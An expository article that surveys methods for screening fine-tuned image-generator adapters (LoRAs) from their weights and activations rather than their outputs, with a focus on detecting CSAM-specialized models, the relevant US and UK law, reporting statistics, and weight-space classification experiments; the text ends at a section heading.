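# Screening fine-tuned image generators from their weights and activations, without generating images

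## Fine-tuned image generators and what can be read inside them

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Some developers publish their generator's weights (the numbers that determine how the network behaves) so that anyone can download them and run the generator on their own machine. These openly released generators are base models. The three that matter most here are Stable Diffusion 1.5, its larger successor SDXL, and FLUX.1 from Black Forest Labs.

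Many users fine-tune a base model by continuing its training on a small set of their own images, such as forty photographs of one person or a few hundred drawings in one style. They usually share the result on sites such as CivitAI and Hugging Face as a LoRA adapter, a small file of changes that are added to the base model. They do not have to state which images they used. *What Lurks Within?* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the labels on these sites as largely supplied by the uploaders and often incomplete or misleading.

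Screening tries to determine what an adapter was fine-tuned on. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) limits the question to whether someone directly fine-tuned the adapter on images from a given category, in which case the adapter is specialized in that category. Specialization is narrower than capability, because a base model can generate many things that nobody fine-tuned it for, and two adapters loaded together may produce images that neither produces alone. Much of this work concerns child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Generating images to test for it is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, so an examiner has only the adapter and the base model to work with.

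### From noise to a picture

All three base models follow the design set out in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). An encoder compresses each training image into a latent, a much smaller array that keeps the visible content and drops imperceptible detail. The generator itself works only on latents. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a grid of 64 by 64 positions, one for every 64 pixels.

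Training consists of spoiling latents and learning to undo the damage. The training program takes a latent z₀, picks a step t at random, and mixes in Gaussian noise ε, an array of independent random numbers drawn from a bell curve:

zₜ = √ᾱₜ · z₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The factor ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. Where it equals 0.64, the noisy latent is 0.8 times the original plus 0.6 times the noise, and the picture is still recognizable. Where it equals 0.04, the proportions are 0.2 and 0.98, and almost nothing of the picture is left. A network called the denoiser receives zₜ, the step t and the caption, and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts its weights to minimize the average squared error of that estimate, ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, caption)‖². Estimating the noise in a half-ruined picture of a cat requires some information about what cats look like, so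 training pushes the weights to encode knowledge of visual content.

Fine-tuning typically keeps this objective but trains on different images. Any evidence of specialization in an adapter comes from repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce the denoising error on one particular set of images.

To generate an image, the user runs the process in reverse. The program starts from a latent of pure noise. The denoiser estimates the noise in it, the program removes part of that estimate, and the two steps repeat. Rombach and colleagues mention 25 to 1,000 repetitions for the diffusion models of their day. A separate decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. Until then, there are only arrays of numbers and no image. Running the denoiser therefore doesn't produce an image by itself, though a fully denoised latent is only one quick operation away from being one.

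The prompt enters through a text encoder, a second network that converts the words into a list of vectors, one per word or word fragment. The denoiser consults them by cross-attention. Each position in the latent yields a query vector Q, each word yields a key vector K and a value vector V, and the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

where d is the length of the vectors. The product QKᵀ scores how well each position matches each word, the softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and the position receives the corresponding blend of the values. Three weight matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, produce the queries, keys and values, and fine-tuning commonly alters them.

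In practice, the program runs the denoiser twice at each step, once with the prompt p and once with an empty prompt, and amplifies the difference between the two outputs. Yuan and colleagues give the rule as ε(z, ∅) + η · (ε(z, p) − ε(z, ∅)), with η greater than 1. A higher η makes the image follow the prompt more closely but makes the results less varied. This is useful for screening because the denoiser also runs with an empty prompt, so an examiner can get a response from an adapter without knowing which words bring out its content.

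### U-Nets and transformers

The denoisers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL are U-Nets. A U-Net passes its input through blocks that shrink it to a coarse grid, then through blocks that enlarge it again, with side connections that carry fine detail from the shrinking blocks to the enlarging ones. *HIDE* (2026), a paper on detecting retouched regions in photographs, describes the version in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Four shrinking blocks take the feature maps from 64 by 64 down to 8 by 8, a single middle block (the bottleneck) works at that resolution, and four enlarging blocks restore the size.

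SDXL has the same overall structure as Stable Diffusion 1.5 but different proportions. Its U-Net has 2.6 billion parameters instead of 860 million, and it uses two text encoders instead of one and represents each token with 2,048 numbers instead of 768 (Podell, English and colleagues, *SDXL*, 2023). The designers also removed the deepest level of the U-Net, so a 128 by 128 latent is reduced to 32 by 32 at the bottleneck, which is less condensed than the older model's 8 by 8 bottleneck.

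FLUX.1's denoiser is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 12 billion parameters. It treats the latent as a sequence of tokens and has no bottleneck. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes the layout. In the first group of blocks, image tokens and text tokens have separate weights but attend to one another in a single joined sequence. In the next 38 blocks, both kinds share the same weights. The model then discards the text tokens and decodes the image tokens. Its noising rule replaces the square roots with a straight line, zₜ = (1 − t)x + tε, where x is the clean latent. The network estimates the velocity ε − x, the direction in which the latent moves along that line as noise increases.

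FLUX.1 has no exact counterpart to a U-Net's middle block, so a screening method built around that block can't be applied to it directly. Suriyakumar and colleagues, who examined all three base models, used one layer from each third of the transformer, which was more a sensible guess than a choice based on theory.

### What an adapter file contains

*LoRA* (Hu, Shen et al., 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation for language models, and users of image generators adopted it almost unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning would change all d × k entries of a base-model weight matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W₀ and learns a change ΔW = BA, where B is a d × r matrix and A is an r × k matrix. The adapted layer uses W₀ + BA. The person fine-tuning the model chooses r, which is called the rank.

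A 320 by 320 matrix has 102,400 entries. At rank 16, B is 320 by 16 and A is 16 by 320, each with 5,120 entries, so the update needs 10,240 numbers, a tenth of the full matrix. That fraction shrinks as the matrix grows. At 1,280 by 1,280, the same rank needs 40,960 numbers instead of 1,638,400, or 2.5 percent. Yuan and colleagues put a rank-32 adapter for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at about 25 MB, while the full model takes about 5 GB. An adapter is small enough to attach to an email, and a sharing site can store a very large number of them.

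The low rank also restricts what ΔW can do. A rank-16 update depends on only 16 independent directions of the layer's 320-dimensional input. If the training images have something in common, the update has to capture it using those few directions. This is one reason to hope that an adapter's weights are easier to interpret than those of a fully retrained model.

Another reason is how training begins. Hu and colleagues set B to zero and fill A with random numbers, so BA is zero and the adapted model starts identical to the base model. Everything in the final product ΔW therefore comes from the fine-tuning run, but the training settings affect it as well as the images. These settings include the rank r, the learning rate, the number of steps and a constant α, because the method multiplies the update by α/r before adding it. Two people who train on the same forty photographs with different settings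 will get different files, and one of the updates may be several times larger than the other.

An adapter does nothing by itself because it modifies a particular base model. The same numbers added to a different model would have a different effect or would not fit at all. This mostly helps screeners, because anyone who wants to use an adapter also needs its base model, so a screener can normally obtain both.

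### Images, activations, weights

An examiner can look for evidence of specialization in the images the adapted model generates, in its activations while it runs, or in the adapter's weights.

In output-based testing, the examiner writes prompts that might bring out the suspected content, generates images, and has a person or an image classifier judge them. The result is direct and easy to explain, but it depends on using the right prompt. Adapter makers often tie their content to an arbitrary trigger phrase and do not always publish it, and Yuan and colleagues report that the search for a working prompt can take hundreds of rounds for one model. If the search fails, the examiner cannot tell whether the adapter is harmless or the right prompt was never tried.

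In activation-space screening, the examiner loads the base model with the adapter attached, feeds the denoiser chosen inputs, and records the outputs of some of its inner layers. The decoder is never run, so no image is produced. The examiner needs a graphics processor and a working copy of the right base model, and must choose which inputs to use, which layers to record, and at which denoising steps to record them. Gaussian probing, the method of Suriyakumar and colleagues, uses random noise as the input and averages the recordings. People can't interpret the raw recordings, so a further step is needed to reach a verdict from them.

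Weight-space screening computes features from the matrices in a file without running the generator. These features can be the matrices' sizes, a compressed version of their entries, or the few directions in which ΔW acts most strongly (its leading singular vectors). The computation is usually fast and cannot produce an image. In *Learning on LoRAs*, Putterman, Lim and colleagues (2024) treat adapters as a type of data that can be collected by the thousand and fed to other networks. Files are hard to compare because adapters differ in rank and in which layers they alter. Even two adapters that behave identically can contain different numbers, because many pairs of B and A multiply to the same ΔW.

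### Why the middle of the network should be informative

An image-editing experiment in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) is the main reason to think that activations in a denoiser's inner layers reveal subject matter, and not only low-level facts about edges and noise.

Kwon and colleagues took trained diffusion models of faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits and, without changing any weights, added a shift Δh to the bottleneck's feature maps during generation. They named these feature maps h-space. To find a shift that would, for example, make a face smile, they used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, and searched for the Δh that moved the picture in the direction from "face" to "smiling face". Each denoising step uses the noise estimate twice, once to predict the clean image and once to point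 back towards the noisy one. A change applied to both uses nearly cancels out, so they applied the shift only to the clean-image prediction.

Shifts at the bottleneck had consistent effects. A shift that produced a smile on one face also did so on others. Doubling it strengthened the effect, and reversing its sign produced the opposite expression, although Kwon and colleagues had not trained for the negative direction. Adding two shifts changed both attributes, and the shifts for a given attribute were roughly the same at different denoising steps. When the researchers instead optimized a shift of the output noise and applied it to other pictures, it distorted those pictures. So this consistency is specific to the bottleneck and isn't found at just any place in the network.

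Screening relies on the reverse inference. If moving the bottleneck activations in a fixed direction changes what the picture is about, then an adapter that changes what the pictures are about should move the activations in some consistent direction, which a classifier might detect. This is plausible, but the editing experiment shows only that an editor can find useful directions by searching for one attribute at a time. It does not show that adapters trained by different people on different images of the same category all move the activations in the same direction. The models were also simpler than the ones people fine-tune today. They were all U-Nets that worked on pixels instead of latents and took no text.

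Later work fills part of the gap. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) applies the idea to latent diffusion and reports that bottleneck activations group by artist and that the groups stay well separated as noise increases. *HIDE* uses features from the frozen U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5, including the middle block, to find regions of a photograph that a diffusion model has repainted. This task is closer to screening than editing is. However, *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) points out that activations vary with the denoising step and the random seed as well as with the prompt, so a single recording is a poor measurement and the natural remedy is to average over many. None of this work covers transformers. The expectation that particular layers carry meaning rests mainly on analogy for FLUX.1, and to a lesser degree for SDXL, so screening experiments have to test it as they go.

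### Training a classifier and grading it

To classify adapters from their activations or weights, researchers first assemble a labelled adapter set, a collection of adapters whose training category they either know, because they trained the adapters themselves, or infer from descriptions, sample pictures and user reports. They convert each adapter Δ into a fixed-length list of numbers Φ(Δ) and fit a classifier that predicts the label from the list. The simplest kind is linear. It multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results, and flags the adapter if the total exceeds a threshold. Suriyakumar and colleagues choose the classifier that minimises the average error on the labelled adapters plus a penalty on large coefficients, which discourages it from relying heavily on quirks of a few examples.

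Suppose, with invented figures, that a researcher tests such a classifier on 200 adapters, of which 40 belong to the target category.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the target category | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Harmless | 8 | 152 | 160 |

Recall is the share of target adapters that the classifier catches, here 36 of 40, or 90 percent. The false positive rate is the share of harmless adapters that it flags, 8 of 160, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 36 of 44, or about 82 percent. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, 188 of 200, or 94 percent. This is less impressive than it seems, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 80 percent accurate.

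Precision depends on the mix of harmful and harmless adapters in the test. If the test had 1,600 harmless adapters instead of 160, the same classifier, with the same 5 percent false positive rate, would raise 80 false flags, and its precision would drop to 31 percent. Published precision figures are therefore a poor guide to precision on a sharing site with a different mix.

All of these figures also depend on the threshold, and lowering it raises both recall and the number of false positives. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen target adapter scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. The invented set contains 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs; if the target adapter has the higher score in 6,080 of them, the AUROC is 0.95. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.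 A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. A site that screens uploads in bulk may tolerate a false positive rate of at most one in a thousand, and the AUROC averages over many thresholds that such a site would never use.

A classifier can also memorize its training labels. With thousands of numbers per adapter and only 200 adapters, some combination of coefficients will almost certainly fit the labels perfectly, whether or not it reflects a real difference between the adapters. Researchers therefore test classifiers on adapters kept out of training. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the set into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, repeat this until each part has been the test set once, and average the results. Scores from small labelled sets are still noisy. Each part of the invented set would hold about 8 target adapters, so a single miss would change that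 part's recall by more than twelve points.

Cross-validation with random splits can inflate a classifier's score. Researchers often train dozens of adapters on different samples of the same image dataset, and a random split puts some of these in both the training and test sets. The classifier may then recognize the dataset by its lighting, cropping or drawing style without learning anything about the category. A leave-dataset-out test avoids this problem by withholding every adapter trained on certain datasets and testing the classifier only on those. Scores usually drop, and the lower score is a better estimate of how the method would perform on a stranger's upload.

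Even that test can miss a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the available data but is unrelated to the content learned. If people who make adapters in the target category tend to choose a higher rank, a classifier can use rank to predict the label in every dataset, including the withheld ones. Shortcuts have to be prevented when the labelled set is made. For their controlled experiments, Suriyakumar and colleagues trained 1,000 adapters per class and randomly varied the rank, learning rate, number of steps, amount of data and choice of altered layers in both classes, so that these settings could not predict the class.

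## When test images cannot or should not be generated

For most adapters, an examiner can lawfully generate some images and look at them. Five problems can interfere with this test: generating the images may be illegal, nobody may know the prompt that produces the content, there may be too many adapters to test, automatic classifiers may misjudge the images, and the images may harm the people who review them. Only the legal problem rules out the test. The other four make it burdensome or unreliable, and they apply to lawful content as well as to CSAM.

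### How much AI-generated abuse material people report

In the United States, online platforms that become aware of CSAM must report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Most of the 2025 increase came from Amazon AI Services, which submitted 1.1 million reports. NCMEC says these concerned potential CSAM detected in datasets for training AI, so they were not reports of generated images. They contained nothing investigators could act on. The other 400,000 or so include more than 7,000 reports of users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM and more than 30,000 of users attempting to generate it.

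NCMEC's *The work never stops* explains that the label covers chats and other activity with some connection to generative AI, as well as images that NCMEC staff judged to be AI-generated. Commentators have often missed how broad it is. A letter published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society complains that the press presented 485,000 reports from the first half of 2025 as an explosion of AI-made images, when 380,000 of them came from Amazon. Zewe's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* makes the same mistake as the press with the 2025 total.

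The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that searches for CSAM online, counts individual items that its analysts have assessed. In October 2026 it announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025, with 6,310 photorealistic still images against just over 4,500, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*. Videos have increased even faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,440 in 2025, according to The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos*. These totals depend on how many analysts are searching and where, but they are a better guide to the amount of generated material than the CyberTipline total because a person has checked every item. Neither the IWF totals nor the CyberTipline total show how many of the images came from fine-tuned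 adapters.

### United States law

Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) compare US law with that of England and Wales in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*. They report that creating or distributing synthetic CSAM is illegal under US federal law and in most states. But in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court extended constitutional free-speech protection to wholly synthetic images, except those that are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Congress responded with the PROTECT Act 2003, which aims the ban on synthetic material at obscene depictions. Under *Miller v. California* (1973), material is obscene if it is patently offensive, it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, and an average person applying community standards would find that it appeals to prurient interest.

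In theory, then, some synthetic images fall outside the ban, but this is of little use to an examiner, who can't know what an image will show until it exists. The *Miller* test also depends on a court's later judgement about context, and no generator setting corresponds to that. If someone trained the adapter on photographs of a real child, the output may well resemble that child. Suriyakumar and colleagues state the rule more strictly than Mai and colleagues do, saying that attempting to generate CSAM is unlawful whatever the person's intent and whether or not the attempt succeeds.

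Good intentions do not create an exception. Mai and colleagues find no federal or state exemption that would let an approved organisation test whether a system can produce CSAM. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, set out what different groups may do, mainly from a US perspective:

| | May access CSAM | May use hashes of known images | May train on CSAM | May generate CSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
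| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI developers and hosting platforms | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | No, with narrow exceptions | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The platforms that receive the adapters cannot test them directly by generating images, and neither can a hotline with a large archive of confirmed material. Police forces can, but Kale and colleagues warn that they may lack the budget or the technical expertise. Developers say they either test a harmless proxy category or skip the test.

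### United Kingdom law and the testing defence

In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers photorealistic AI-generated images of child abuse through the term "pseudo-photograph". Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 deals with non-realistic ones, such as cartoons and drawings. Neither statute gives researchers a general licence to generate such images to test a model.

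Parliament has started to create a defence for authorised testers through section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which allows the Secretary of State to make the necessary regulations. The testing must investigate either whether a technology "may have been made or adapted" to create prohibited material or whether anyone could use it for that. The first purpose is close to the question of specialization and the second to the wider question of capability. Section 112 lists the offences the defence could cover, including extreme pornography, certain offences involving intimate images of adults, and the offences about images of children.

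Section 111 has been in force throughout the United Kingdom since 29 June 2026, but it only gives the Secretary of State power to make regulations. Section 252 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* requires both Houses of Parliament to approve a draft first. The defence therefore does not yet protect anyone, and Mai and colleagues describe it as commenced but not yet operational.

The Act does not specify what kind of organisation may become an authorised tester. CARE's *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) names the technology industry and child protection charities as the intended users. The regulations may attach conditions to each authorisation, charge fees, and make breaching the conditions an offence. Once the regulations exist, the UK will license a few organisations to run output-based tests that remain illegal for everyone else. A hosting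 platform in the United States would still have no exemption under American law.

### Legal risks that remain without an image

An examiner who generates no images still has to possess the adapter. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition covers information in electronic form, which is broad enough to include an adapter file. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland. The official text of 25 August 2026 still lists all three sections as not in force, although the Free Press Journal reports that adapting a model into such a generator is already illegal.

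Several defences would matter to screeners. One protects people who did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what they possessed. Another covers acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and others cover the intelligence services and Ofcom, the communications regulator. The government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet* adds that the testing defence could permit relevant organisations to possess image generators for testing. Mai and colleagues cite similar laws in two American states. Tennessee's HB 0769 criminalizes knowingly possessing tools designed to create CSAM, and a Texas statute concerns systems intended solely to produce it.

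These laws depend on what someone made or adapted a tool for. A general-purpose base model is not automatically a CSA image-generator just because it can produce illegal images. An adapter that someone trained to produce them is much closer to the definition, so evidence of specialization is relevant in a way that evidence of capability alone would not be.

Official guidance in both countries also treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image, which stops people from avoiding the law by storing pictures in another format. Mai and colleagues ask whether this could extend to a model's weights. They doubt it, because a compressed file encodes one picture, while weights encode a function that can produce many. Attempts to recover training images from weights have had limited success. One study they cite found only 109 near copies among 350,000 of the most duplicated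 training examples.

A fully denoised latent looks more like the compressed file, since the decoder turns it into one specific picture. If a court took that view, an examiner could not make a complete generation run lawful just by leaving out the decoder. Activation-space methods carry less legal risk if they never produce such a latent. Suriyakumar told Zewe that Gaussian probing uses no prompt and never runs the model to the end.

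### Unknown prompts

Unpublished trigger words are mainly a problem for negative results. Suppose an examiner generates 300 images from ordinary prompts and none shows the suspected content. If one ordinary prompt in a hundred produced that content, the probability of seeing none in 300 images would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The examiner can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1 percent for prompts like these.

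If the content depends on an undocumented word, ordinary prompts may never produce it, and generating 30,000 images would be no more informative than generating 300. The examiner needs different prompts and cannot know when they have searched enough. Automated searches help in some cases, but Yuan and colleagues found that they can be slow.

A positive result is easier to interpret, because one image of the suspected content proves that the adapted model can produce it. To show that the adapter is responsible, the examiner can repeat the run on the base model with the same prompt and starting noise. This control is worthwhile because even unmodified base models can generate illegal material unintentionally, according to evidence cited in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute.

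Not knowing which prompts to test makes it hard to clear an adapter, but confirming a suspicion is much easier when a working prompt is available. For CSAM, that has no practical value outside law enforcement, because using the prompt is unlawful even when it is known.

### The number of adapters

Published figures for the number of new models vary widely. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that users train hundreds of thousands of new adapters on CivitAI in a single month, citing a case study by Runpod, which supplies the site with computing power. This figure counts all adapters trained, including many that users may never share. Zewe refers to thousands of model variations published online each month. Whether output-based testing is feasible depends largely on which figure applies.

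Screening 200,000 adapters a month with, for illustration, 100 test images each would require 20 million images. At three seconds per image, about 23 graphics processors running continuously could generate them, which a large platform can afford. Reviewing the images is harder, because at two seconds each it would take people about 11,000 hours, or the full working month of roughly 70 reviewers.

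With 5,000 adapters a month, the same assumptions give 500,000 images and about 280 hours of review, which is less than two people's full-time work. Scale alone therefore doesn't rule out output-based testing, at least for a platform that receives thousands of uploads a month and uses a fixed list of prompts. But searching for hidden triggers might take thousands of images per adapter instead of 100.

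A platform could also generate images only for adapters that users have reported or that a faster screening method has ranked as suspicious. Where the content is lawful to generate, this would combine the speed of weight-space screening with direct inspection of images. It would still miss any harmful adapter that nobody reported and that the first screen ranked low.

### Automatic image classifiers

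A classifier could reduce the reviewers' workload by checking the images first. Platforms already use two kinds of automatic check: hash matching and classifiers. Hash matching compares an image with fingerprints of known material, so it works well for recirculated pictures but cannot recognise newly generated ones. Detecting those requires a classifier that analyses the content itself.

Kale and colleagues say that sensitive imagery is hard to classify reliably, and that harmless content such as children's medical images is hard to separate from harmful content. They also note that no standard CSAM evaluation dataset exists, since it would be illegal for most researchers to access one. Africa and colleagues add that developers of output classifiers rarely disclose their benchmarks. These are good reasons not to take a classifier's accuracy on trust, but they don't show how often classifiers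 misjudge synthetic images, so the evidence for this condition is weaker than for the others.

Even a fairly accurate classifier can lead a platform to investigate many harmless adapters if it judges many images from each one. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless images, and the platform investigates any adapter with at least one flagged image. If the errors were independent, a harmless adapter would have a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting through 100 images without a flag, so the platform would investigate 63 percent of its harmless adapters. Requiring five flagged images instead of one would reduce these false alarms, but the platform would then miss adapters that produce harmful content only occasionally.

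The errors are unlikely to be independent, because the images from one adapter resemble each other. An adapter for medical illustration might trigger the same mistake in most of its images, while an adapter for landscapes might never trigger it. Averaging over more images wouldn't correct such mistakes. Platforms would have to measure the false positive rate per adapter, using the kinds of adapter that people upload.

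Image classifiers also cannot settle some of the questions, although they can rank images for review. Under the *Miller* test, obscenity depends on community standards and on the value of the work as a whole. Whether a picture shows an identifiable person depends on whom one compares it with. Mai and colleagues note that guidance on intimate images does not specify how close a resemblance must be, and that human judgements of identity can differ from computed similarity scores.

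### Harm to reviewers

Someone has to look at the images that the classifier is unsure about. Kale and colleagues, citing earlier research, list trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder among the risks of exposure to CSAM. Suriyakumar and colleagues say that evaluating model outputs related to hate speech or non-consensual intimate imagery can also be a heavy psychological burden, and that few people may have the expertise to do it reliably.

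The harm to reviewers presumably depends on how many images they see and how disturbing those images are. Testing an adapter that imitates watercolours poses no such risk, and checking a few borderline pictures of lawful adult content is probably less harmful than viewing abuse material all day. A platform can limit exposure by screening the adapters first, so that reviewers never see images from most of them. For lawful content, the risk to reviewers is more a reason to generate fewer images, and to rotate and support staff, than a reason to generate none.

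Most organisations cannot legally generate CSAM to test a model, so their testing does not create this risk. The UK defence would change that for authorised testers, who could produce the material and would then have to judge it. Mai and colleagues list protection for researchers among the problems a testing exemption leaves unresolved. An authorised tester might therefore prefer to screen weights or activations first and generate images only when the result is uncertain.

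### Where generating images remains the better test

When the images are lawful, an examiner learns more from seeing what an adapter produces than from a classifier's score. For example, a site may want to check whether an adapter reproduces a particular artist's style, or whether one with a harmless description generates adult pornography. The site can show the images to the uploader, a moderator or a court, who don't need to understand the denoiser's inner layers.

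Generating images is also a more direct way to measure a model's capability, which can extend to combinations absent from its training data. Kale and colleagues demonstrated this with harmless categories, training diffusion models on pictures of people with blond hair and, separately, on pictures of people wearing eyeglasses. The models could then generate blond people wearing eyeglasses, although no training picture showed both. A single prompt revealed this ability, which could not have been learned from an accurate list of the training categories.

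Sometimes the weights are not available to examine. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked 155 face-swap services to place faces on nude images. Seventy percent complied, and the rest had some form of safeguard. The companies behind such services do not share their models, so the researchers could not have used a weight-space or activation-space method. They also wanted to test the whole service, including any filters around the model, and could do that only by using it.

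Output-based testing also helps develop the methods meant to replace it. For lawful categories, researchers can generate more images to find mislabelled adapters before training a classifier on them. Most researchers can't run this check for CSAM, so they depend on proxy categories or on labels from an authorised organisation.

### What descriptions record

If generating images is unlawful or too expensive, a platform might hope to rely on what comes with the file: its title, description and tags, and the training record that some software stores inside it. Africa and colleagues surveyed these for 63,288 image-generation adapters on one large hosting platform. The amount of information depended mostly on which software people had used for training:

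| Training record | Share of adapters | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 21% | Learning rate, optimizer, information about the image dataset, frequency of captions and trigger words |
| Minimal | 45% | Base model, number of steps or epochs, one trigger word |
| Other | 34% | Varies with the software |

About four in five adapters thus lack the detailed record. Two adapters trained on the same pictures can come with very different amounts of information because their makers used different programs. A missing record is therefore not a sign of bad intent, and a platform that treated it as one would flag most of its users.

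The detailed records have limits too. They list the settings and caption words, but the images stay on the trainer's computer. A caption may be wrong, and a dataset can have any name. The people who share an adapter also control its description, so the platform has the least reason to trust the text in the cases that concern it most.

Africa and colleagues also searched the 13,224 detailed records for settings that can accompany hidden behaviour. About 12.4 percent had a rare trigger word, either a made-up string or one of a few conventional placeholder tokens. Regularization, which adds ordinary images to the training so that the adapter does not disturb the base model's other abilities, appeared in 1.6 percent. Only 22 records, or 0.2 percent, had both.

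Both settings have ordinary uses. Hobbyists commonly attach a rare word to the person or object they are training on, and regularization keeps an adapter from making every face look the same. The 22 adapters therefore can't be counted as discoveries of hidden harmful content. The low number also doesn't show that hidden content is rare, because it comes from the one-fifth of the sample with detailed records, on a public platform, and doesn't cover adapters that people exchange elsewhere. Africa and colleagues conclude only that this openly recorded form of hiding is rare in their sample.

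Descriptions remain useful for sorting. An adapter whose title advertises prohibited content can go to a moderator without further analysis, and a stated trigger word saves time in any lawful output-based test. But the survey also found that weight files are a much more consistent source of information. Whatever the uploader had written, Africa and colleagues could read the rank for 91.5 percent of the adapters and the list of altered layers for 92.4 percent. They could identify the base model for 98.1 percent. FLUX models accounted for 68.7 percent, SDXL for 18.5 percent and Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 4 percent, so a screening method that works only on U-Nets would miss most of the adapters on this platform.

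## Classifying adapters by their raw weights

The simplest way to screen an adapter from its weights is to arrange them in one long list and train a classifier on many such lists. Duszenko and Bielak (2025), in *Towards weight-space interpretation of Low-Rank Adapters for Diffusion Models*, tried this on about 100,000 adapters that they trained themselves. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Weight Space of Customized Diffusion Models*, had already released 64,974 adapters, each for a different person. Duszenko and Bielak's collection covers a much wider range of subjects.

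### The 100,000 adapters

Duszenko and Bielak took their training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their ten broad classes, including dogs, cats, airplanes, cars, fruit and vegetables, contain 264 narrower concepts, such as individual dog breeds. For each adapter, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for 200 steps on between 4 and 15 photographs of one concept. Each class accounted for a tenth of the adapters. This took 2,096 GPU hours, or a little over a minute per adapter.

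Every run used a rank and α of 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001, and the adapter altered only the query and value matrices of the attention layers. The caption was always "a photo of sks" followed by the name of the broad class, such as "dog". "Sks" is a made-up trigger word in the style of DreamBooth, a popular method for teaching a generator a new subject from a few pictures. The training data for a beagle adapter and a poodle adapter therefore differed only in the photographs.

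Duszenko and Bielak published the collection in four sizes, nominally 1,000, 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 adapters. The three larger sets actually contain about 9,170, 45,400 and 91,700, according to Duszenko's Hugging Face page. They ran their experiments on all but the largest set, which they left for later because classifying that many long lists needed too much computing power.

### Five ways to describe an adapter

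At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, so each altered matrix contributes two vectors to the file. The 64 altered matrices give 128 vectors, which contain 99,648 numbers in total. Duszenko and Bielak's first description, the flattened weights, is all of these numbers laid end to end.

The second uses principal component analysis (PCA) to shorten the list. PCA finds the direction in the 99,648-dimensional space along which the adapters in the collection differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. Keeping the first 200 directions reduces each adapter to 200 coordinates. PCA ignores the labels, so it helps only if the differences between classes are among the larger differences between adapters.

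The other three use summary statistics: the mean, standard deviation, median, minimum, maximum, skewness (how lopsided the values are) and kurtosis (how extreme the outliers are). One version calculates these once over the whole adapter, which gives 7 numbers, and another calculates them for each of the 128 vectors, which gives 896. The last version multiplies B by A to get ΔW for each of the 64 matrices and calculates the statistics on each ΔW, which gives 448. Only this version always gives the same result for two adapters that share ΔW but split it differently between B and A.

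Duszenko and Bielak fed each description to a small neural network with three hidden layers and had it predict which of the ten classes the adapter belonged to. They trained it on 70 percent of the adapters, used 10 percent to decide when to stop training, and tested on the remaining 20 percent. They repeated this ten times with different random seeds. Guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. The average accuracies were:

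| Description | Numbers per adapter | 1,000 adapters | 10,000 adapters | 50,000 adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened weights | 99,648 | 15.6% | 65.8% | 93.3% |
| Principal components | 200 (1,000 for the largest set) | 42.2% | 81.4% | 78.3% |
| Statistics, whole adapter | 7 (5 for the largest set) | 16.2% | 64.8% | 93.2% |
| Statistics, each vector | 896 | 33.2% | 44.2% | 63.7% |
| Statistics, each ΔW | 448 | 37.5% | 52.6% | 44.5% |

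### Why the flattened weights need so many adapters

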